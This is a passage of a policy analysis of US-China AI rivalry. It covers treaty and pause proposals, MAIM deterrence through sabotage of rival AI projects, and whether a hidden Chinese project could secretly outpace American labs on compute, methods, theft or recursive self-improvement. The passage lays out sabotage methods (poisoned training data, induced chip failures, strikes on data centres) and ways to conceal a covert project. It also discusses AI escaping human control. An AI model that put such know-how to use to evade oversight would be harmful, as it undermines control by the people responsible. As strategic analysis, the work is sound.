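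In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei moved from his general plan to proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He repeated that stopping AI development would be neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, his objection is about trusting China, and better verification could address it. If he would not, he thinks the benefits of AI are worth the remaining risk, and no treaty would change that view.

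### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, wants to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. People could keep using today's safe applications.

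The ban on research covers work that brings superintelligence closer and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Banning the second kind helps prevent a hidden rival. If a researcher found a way to train a powerful model on a few hundred chips, limits on large data centres would no longer stop a state from building one secretly, even if every country obeyed the rest of the treaty. But this research is difficult to ban, and a state could employ a small team to do it in secret.

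Scher and colleagues assume the parties distrust each other, so they make verification central to the agreement. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist. Kokotajlo's plan is less restrictive. It would forbid an explosion of automated AI research but let progress continue at a more familiar pace, reaching superintelligence around 2040.

The common criticism that such proposals ask America to stop alone is mostly wrong. Even Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme group of this kind, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs.

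If Washington has measured its lead over China correctly, it can safely slow AI development without a treaty, but only by as many months as it is ahead. A treaty could allow a slowdown of years, and inspections might give Washington more information about Chinese AI than it has now. But a country that obeyed a treaty for years while its rival cheated could end up very far behind.

Commentators also disagree about when to negotiate. The blog Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, so even people who want a treaty should want a lead. Katzke and Futerman would answer that a growing lead would frighten China into acting against it.

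### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* notes in Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism.

US and Chinese officials discussed AI again before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi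 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications.

In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet. The White House had said the next round would take place by November. Neither government appears to have announced that the round took place or produced anything, although officials may have counted the Shenzhen talks as that round.

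The clearest result from Shenzhen is the understanding of 19 November on human involvement in military decisions. The public knows of it from Bessent's description on television, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA, so it is hard to say which decisions it covers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

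None of these agreements restricts what either country may build. A state with a hidden system could take part in the dialogue, swap advice on testing and keep a human in its chain of command without revealing it. The incident channel is a little more demanding, because a state whose secret system got out of control would have to choose between warning its rival and keeping the secret.

Chinese officials have been much less friendly to Amodei's plan. China's commerce ministry criticised his September essay within days. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) links the reaction to the essay's further request that Washington stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposal a coordinated attempt to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested. But it also said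 the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Tom's Hardware adds that China's standards agency, working with the country's internet regulator, has warned that AI may go beyond human control and must be monitored.

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma exists only if both governments would rather hold back together than race. The agencies' warning is some evidence that officials in Beijing also see the danger. But the agencies ask only for monitoring, and a government can monitor its own AI while racing.

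## The case for deterrence and the case for doubting the threat

A threat of sabotage requires neither a lead nor trust, whereas racing works only if the United States wins and a treaty works only if China keeps it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear strike and still destroy the other.

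### Threatening to break a rival's AI

Katzke and Futerman warn that a state might attack a rival's nearly finished superintelligence project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger acts as a deterrent, because a state that expects an attack has less reason to start such a project. A government would have grounds to attack even if it expected the rival to lose control of the system, since that would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, and they hope the resulting stalemate will postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations.

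The attacks would escalate, starting with spying on developers' phones and internal messages. Covert sabotage would come next. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might make chips fail more often, so that the finished model turned out mediocre. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might never be sure what had happened. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If covert methods failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

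MAIM threatens to strike an AI project before it has harmed anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, because the project fails either way.

The clearest trigger for an attack is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without humans. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either country could get a decisive lead, since the two are only months apart. Hendrycks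 and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an enormous one.

For the threat to work, a state must be able to see the rival's project, reach it, disable it for long enough to matter, and convince the rival that it would do so. Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that a state could reach the project. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike while it was being built. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences.

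In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questions whether sabotage would disable a project for long. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the two countries sabotage each other and both keep advancing, only more slowly, though he admits the sample is small. Mazarr argues in his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

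A delay of a few months could still let the saboteur catch up. But a government that thinks world domination is at stake will probably put up with delays, so the threat may have to extend to targets outside AI, which would make it more dangerous and harder to believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect deterrence to depend on missile threats alone if AI projects later learn to resist hacking. They consider relying on those threats alone dangerously unstable.

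Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the odds that MAIM would work if the United States were ahead and China sabotaged its progress. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American work by at least six months. If it caused that delay, he gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working.

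### Deterring a project nobody can see

Deterrence by threat of sabotage depends on a state being able to see its rival's project, and secrecy undermines that. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. That may be true of the largest ones, but a satellite image does not show whether the computers inside serve customers or train a secret model.

In his AI Frontiers essay on this problem, Jason Ross Arnold says a state could err in either direction. American intelligence might miss an important new model design in China and fail to act. Or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. He thinks the United States has the harder intelligence job, because China can watch its own people more closely and its leading laboratories have close ties to the state, although its open-weight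 models do reveal some information. Spying on a project to check its progress also looks much like stealing from it. If each government fears that the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first.

MAIM also gives a state that takes the threat of sabotage seriously good reason to hide its work, and hidden projects are the kind MAIM handles worst. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists concealing facilities among the standard defences against attack. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its own AI infrastructure, and an American programme that did so would look suspiciously covert to Beijing.

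Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections can solve this, because the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. MIRI finds the argument circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot observe, and to observe it, the state would need the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. The state could threaten ordinary data centres or other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and probably without precedent. Even successful blackmail might not expose a covert project, because the rival could open every declared site and still hide an undeclared one.

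Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least adds warnings and inspections. They also make three more specific replies:

- Most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.
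- A threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has used one to take down the power grid.
- A rival that hardens its project and refuses inspections reveals hostile intentions.

The reply about timing assumes that the rival notices the recursion when it starts. Suppose the recursion takes nine months to produce superintelligence, and intelligence agencies need six months to find it and two more to confirm what it is. The rival then has one month to escalate through the whole series of attacks. The comparison with the power grid has a similar weakness, because Americans would know at once if the lights went out, whereas a recursion could go unnoticed. Refusing to admit inspectors is some evidence of bad intentions, but a government might also refuse because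 it feared industrial espionage.

Delaney also notes that sabotage is most useful when AI improves at a moderate pace. If progress is too fast, a rival has no time to react, and if it is too slow, nobody gets a decisive lead and there is nothing to deter. His 70% estimate depends on American security being too weak to stop China from following the work. Washington could not assume the same about a covert Chinese project. Replacing 70% with 30% lowers his total to about 11%.

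Deterrence could still slow down a project that nobody has found. The threat may lead its owner to spend money and time on hiding and hardening the project instead of on research.

Two RAND proposals would prepare for attacks and rely much less on threats. Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI work. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and protect its infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would also make the American AI industry harder to knock out. These measures would work better than MAIM against a hidden rival, because a well-protected power grid is useful even if Washington never finds the system attacking it. They would do less against a rival with an overwhelming lead. Mazarr's strategy therefore depends partly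 on his view that such a lead is unlikely, which he holds because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields.

### Qian's doubts about a secret advantage

Some writers doubt the threat much more broadly. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence. Qian thinks that American fear of Chinese AI is more a psychological problem than a factual one. She asks whether popular claims about Chinese advantages are true, and whether those advantages would matter if American companies slowed down. Three of the claims concern the talent, electricity and data that go into making AI.

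People who worry that America is losing AI talent to China point to researchers who have returned, such as Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. She concludes that the flow of talent still favours the United States.

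Her figures are evidence against a mass return, but a covert project could also recruit people who never left China. Qian also sees a sign of weakness in DeepSeek's size, noting that it had only a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek surprised Washington with R1, so a small team can evidently do this, and it is easier to hide than a large one.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that China has less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of the total. Neither point would matter much to a government that could direct power to one priority site. Her better argument is that China lacks advanced chips and memory, and electricity cannot replace them. Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run but does not increase their supply.

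Qian challenges the claim that China's surveillance system and closed internet give its developers data that Americans cannot get. She points out that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries pre-train mostly on the same Western internet. Pre-training also matters less than it did. She cites an estimate that it used 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 7% by late 2026, while post-training would rise from 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specialised data, and the Chinese industry that supplies it is still young.

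Access to data might be the biggest difference between a state project and the companies Qian describes. Although Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other, the government could order them to. But the factory and business data that worry the U.S.-China Commission would probably help more with manufacturing than with the general research ability that a hidden frontier model would need.

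Qian thinks people keep mistaking China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for useful abilities, and a few striking examples for the general pattern. American companies have encouraged this. Transformer traces the fear of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which American companies soon cited when they wanted to avoid regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War".

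The fear could be correct even if people hold it for bad reasons. The best reply to Qian is that her evidence covers only what outsiders can observe in China, and a covert project might depend on one algorithmic insight that her figures would not reveal. But that project would also need researchers, chips and data from the same limited national supply, so evidence of scarcity counts against a secret project as well as a public one. Her findings should make a hidden Chinese lead seem less likely, though they cannot rule it out.

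Her argument is stronger when she asks how large a lead would ever be enough. The range of American policies suggests to her that the answer is always "larger", which would make "get ahead first" a permanent argument against slowing down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking instead what the gap would become if America slowed down, which would at least give Washington a number to debate. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the lead would shrink by six months. If Chinese companies made only nine months' progress because they had less American work to learn from, it would shrink by three.

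### Inventing a technology and spreading it

There is also reason to doubt the threat even if the secret system exists. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power mainly by spreading important technologies through their economies, and less by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power, partly because so many of its manufacturers adopted new machine tools. In the 1980s, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

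The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from getting people and organisations to adopt them, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They compare AI to the electric motor. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the new motors, which took about forty years.

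A government that keeps an AI system secret gives up much of this benefit. Its companies cannot build products with the system, its engineers do not learn to use it, and customers do not help pay for it. Even the government's own discoveries need outside work because, as Mazarr notes, someone has to validate a scientific result or manufacture a new product.

Chinese policy seems to follow this reasoning. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, says Beijing concentrates on cheap, exportable, open-weight models because it thinks the dominant AI power may not be the one with the best model. Graham Webster, in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, defines a lead by what a particular user can do with a system. By that definition, China already leads for users who need a capable model they can run on their own computers without anyone's permission.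 A withheld system would give a lead only to its owner's agencies.

The argument about spreading technology does not necessarily favour China. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, think weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices will keep China from taking the lead. If they are right, Beijing gains less from openness than it hopes, so it would give up less by keeping a system secret.

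A state may also want power that does not depend on the wider economy. The atomic bomb gave the United States a new military capability in 1945 without spreading to any other industry. A single intelligence agency might be enough to use AI for hacking or code-breaking. A government could also sell a new alloy while hiding the AI that designed it. The examples given by Ding, and by Narayanan and Kapoor, concern economic change over decades, but a war could be over much sooner.

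The more radical reply is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI. Such an AI needs only one user, the laboratory that owns it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold it back. If the resulting systems could also design machines and run factories, they might do much of the adapting that took earlier societies decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could well bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

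The same paper gives the sceptics' answer that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Better AI could speed up both, but a covert project would also have to hide them, and factories and test sites are much harder to hide than a file of weights. Some plans are also almost impossible to test. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nobody could realistically rehearse destroying a rival's entire nuclear force, and that the rival could add decoys and disconnect its launch controls from outside networks. A secret superintelligence might design such an attack, but its owner would have to launch it without knowing whether it would work.

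## Could a rival build a much more capable system?

Public evidence indicates that China is several months behind in AI and short of compute. To get well ahead in secret, a Chinese project would have to close that gap and then keep advancing without a stronger model to learn from.

### The measured gap

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. The scores are estimates with wide margins of error. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, but its plausible range is 148 to 159, which overlaps with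 the range for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April, from its own tests, that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The lag varies by ability. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model from six months earlier, but at hacking it performed about as well as one from only four months earlier.

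A month later the gap in hacking looked much wider. British and American government testers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to build a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated break-in at a company, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the simulated company had no defenders. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

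Other reports say the gap has almost gone. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. These figures conflict with the others less than they seem to, because a small difference in score can take months to close. On Epoch's index, eight points is only about 5% of GPT-5.5's score. The date of a comparison also matters. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times, because American companies had released newer models.

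These tests leave out unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. The true gap is larger than the measured one if Chinese companies release their best models sooner than American companies do, but it could be smaller or even reversed if a Chinese agency has a model that no company sells.

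### How many chips a project would need

Compute is the main reason to doubt that a reversal has happened. Astral Codex Ten estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, but several companies share the American chips, while Beijing could put Chinese chips into one project. If the largest American developer controlled 30% of American compute, a figure chosen only for illustration, a project that took every AI chip in China would have a third as much compute as that developer. It would also shut down AI work at Alibaba, DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer, which would be hard to hide. A project that took 30% of China's AI chips would have a tenth as much compute as the American developer.

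China can get chips by making them, importing them with or without a licence, or renting them abroad. Chinese manufacturers need advanced memory as well as processors, and Qian says China is short of both. Licensed imports have been small so far, and smuggled chips are hard to count. Rented capacity has shrunk since Washington tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has fewer chips, and that data centres elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software for them. A covert project would have good reason to use domestic chips too, because foreign sellers and data centres would have no record of them.

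A single training run needs fewer chips than these national comparisons suggest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that during training. At that rate, about 29,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, so a government would have to combine the chips for about 17 runs of that size to reach 10²⁶.

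A determined state could probably pay for the final training run. It would have more trouble paying for the work around that run, such as the experiments that show which methods to use, the reinforcement learning afterwards and the AI systems that help with the research. But a secret project has no customers, so it could use all its chips for research, while an American company needs many of its chips to serve customers.

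### What a smaller project would have to discover

Better methods can make up for having fewer chips. One estimate, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a similar figure, a threefold reduction each year.

A project with a tenth of the leader's compute has to halve the compute it needs about 3.3 times just to match the leader's result, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. At eight months per halving, that is 27 months, or 2.2 years, of progress. All of it must come from insights the leader does not have, because the leader also gains from any insight both sides have.

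The answer depends on the size of the project and the speed of progress. This table keeps the assumptions above and also shows the slowest and fastest rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which are twofold and sixfold savings each year:

| Share of China's chips in the project | Compute compared with the largest American developer | Years of secret insights needed if methods improve twofold a year | If needs halve every eight months | If methods improve sixfold a year |
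|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | One third | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 30% | One tenth | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | One thirtieth | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Each figure would be a year higher for a project that wanted to be a year ahead in methods as well as make up for its lack of chips.

Chinese developers have closed gaps much faster than this when following someone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, though it labels the figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later, scored within two points of GPT-5, and used about an eleventh of the compute. By the eight-month rule, a saving that large should have taken more than two years. Moonshot may have found some excellent methods of its own, but it was also following American work, which a project trying to pass the frontier could not do for long.

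Compute is also a poor guide to what a particular company will achieve. Epoch's speculative compute estimate for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶, more than 80 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher. If a leader uses its chips inefficiently, rivals can catch up more easily than the table implies.

### How long a laboratory can keep its progress private

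The calculation assumes that a project could gather a year or more of insights before anyone else found them. OpenAI's recent history makes this more believable. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text before any post-training. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8.

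Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it previously did in about three and a half years. Competitors had seen OpenAI's new models get better, but they learned how sharply the trend had changed only when OpenAI chose to publish it, about nine months after the change. They still cannot tell from the figures which methods were responsible.

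OpenAI gives most of the credit to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw offers this as a more ordinary explanation than AI speeding up its own development. The ordinary explanation is still troubling for anyone worried about a hidden rival, because it suggests that a laboratory can build up two years of research with little to show for it and then turn it into much better models within months.

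The comparison has limits. OpenAI had one of the world's largest supplies of chips to apply the research once it was ready. The jump may also be partly a product of measurement. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its own base model on the same text, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean that other developers soon find similar methods, but Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, so its result is weak evidence of independent discovery.

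Pretraining is also only part of building a capable model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to OpenAI by publishing his company's loss figures and explaining what loss leaves out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his examples in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and GPT-4o only 127. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering.

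That one change was worth about 15 points, nearly twice the recent gap between open-weight and closed models. It is the best example of an insight large enough to put a follower ahead, but such a lead can also disappear quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and by February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 had briefly matched the best American system, according to Business Today. DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked. If OpenAI had kept o1 secret, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to match it. A Chinese agency that kept an equivalent discovery secret could hope to delay American developers in the same way.

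### Insights that need many chips

A small project faces a further difficulty if its discoveries work well only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the key insights behind past progress were of this kind. In an example with invented numbers from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a new model design saves only 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ calculations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient.

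If the benefit grows steadily between those two sizes, a run of 10²⁴ would still become about three times as efficient. With a tenth of the compute, the project would therefore lose only part of the benefit. Finding the insight would be harder, because researchers can easily overlook a 10% saving in a small experiment and a project short of chips can run few large ones. This supports Anthropic's argument that the side with more chips should also make more discoveries.

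Chinese developers don't fit that argument well. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critique of Gundlach and colleagues, points out that their experiments tested six older techniques and left out most of what DeepSeek and Moonshot have used recently. For example, DeepSeek-V3 has layers divided into 256 specialised parts, only eight of which process each piece of text, so the model can be very large without needing proportionally more computation to run. Moonshot used a new training method that kept Kimi K2 stable through 15.5 trillion pieces of text. Chinese laboratories have evidently found valuable methods despite a shortage of chips, and perhaps because of it. They also published these methods, so American companies could use them too.

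Better data may matter more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 3.6 years' worth of secret progress to match the leader.

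The experiment's largest runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so it probably missed much of the benefit of designs that need large scale. The result is still relevant to secrecy, because a team can improve a dataset without any unusual building or equipment, and nobody outside would know.

### Stealing and copying

Theft could let a rival catch up with the leader almost at once. Anthropic's share prospectus says the company delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights better, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The post complains that nobody outside the company can confirm the delay.

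The Soviet atomic bomb is the usual precedent. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the American plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb closely followed that design and was tested in August 1949, years earlier than most American analysts had expected. Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed four years after the first American test, largely because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A state that stole training methods would likewise still need chips, but stolen weights would be a finished product that anyone with enough electricity could copy.

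Neither kind of theft puts the thief ahead by itself, because the victim still has everything the thief took. A thief could pull ahead by adding something of its own. Suppose China has a year's worth of methods that no American company knows, but its best model is still behind because it has too few chips. If it stole an American company's strongest internal model and improved it with those methods, it would benefit from both countries' research, while the Americans had only their own. This is the shortest route to a hidden Chinese lead, but it requires a successful theft, a real discovery, and enough compute to combine them.

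Distillation is slower but much better documented. The Korea Times reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the American accusation of September 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

Distillation works worst for abilities that the teacher model's owner hides. The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many dangerous requests, so a student model would have few good answers to learn from. But GLM-5.2 lagged by only four months in hacking, less than it lagged overall, so the explanation does not fit every Chinese model.

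A student model can surpass its teacher in some fields if its developer trains it further, for example on mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. For that training, the developer relies on its own compute and ideas, and faces the same limits as any other developer. American companies are also making distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning.

### A new approach, or faster research

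The eight-month rule describes the average result of many improvements, most of them small. A completely different way of building AI might need far less compute, in which case past averages would be no guide. Pachocki notes that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and he thinks AI could find many of them at once as soon as 2027. A small Chinese team might find one first. There is little evidence either way, because nobody can measure how many such insights remain undiscovered. The reasoning models are a modest precedent for a breakthrough of this kind, but a large American company developed them from existing models.

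Recursive self-improvement would help a rival only if its AI improved itself faster than America's did. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The acceleration was much clearer when METR included unreleased models.

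Suppose a hidden Chinese project is seven months behind, measured in months of progress at the old speed. If American developers now make two months of progress every month and the project also makes two, it never catches up. If it makes three, it draws level in seven months and is seven months ahead after another seven. To make three, it would have to run its research faster than Anthropic with a weaker model and probably fewer chips. Stealing a model would remove the first of those handicaps. An American slowdown would also help the project. If its competitors went back to making one month of progress every month while it kept making two, it would catch up in seven months.

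A secret Chinese system about as good as the best American ones is quite possible, particularly after a theft. A much better one is unlikely at present. China would need to make a large discovery and keep it secret, or combine a theft with a smaller discovery. In either case, it would also need enough chips to use the discovery before an American company found something similar.

### What would settle the question

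The next year will test how much Chinese developers depend on foreign chips and on distilling foreign models, because American officials have restricted rented chips and American companies have made distillation harder. If Chinese models fall from about seven months behind to a year or more, their developers were depending heavily on both, and a secret project could not easily have got ahead without them. If the gap stays the same or shrinks, China has more compute or better methods of its own than outsiders thought. Z.ai's delays suggest the gap will grow, but a few late releases are weak evidence.

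Researchers could also test downloadable Chinese models for unexplained efficiency. Microsoft's figure shows that one company can measure its base model on another's test, although developers that divide text into pieces differently would need a common unit. If a Chinese base model predicted new text far better than its known training compute should allow, its developer would probably have unpublished methods. An ordinary result would be weaker evidence against hidden methods, since a state could keep its best ones out of public models.

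Davidson wants AI companies to publish how much compute their new methods save at different scales. That would show whether a project with a tenth of the compute could find the important insights. The most useful figure on compute itself would be the number of AI chips that China has made, bought or smuggled but that its known companies aren't using. A secret project could hardly have trained a frontier model with a few thousand missing chips, but with 100,000 it could have done so several times.

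## Could the project be detected or ruled out by inspection?

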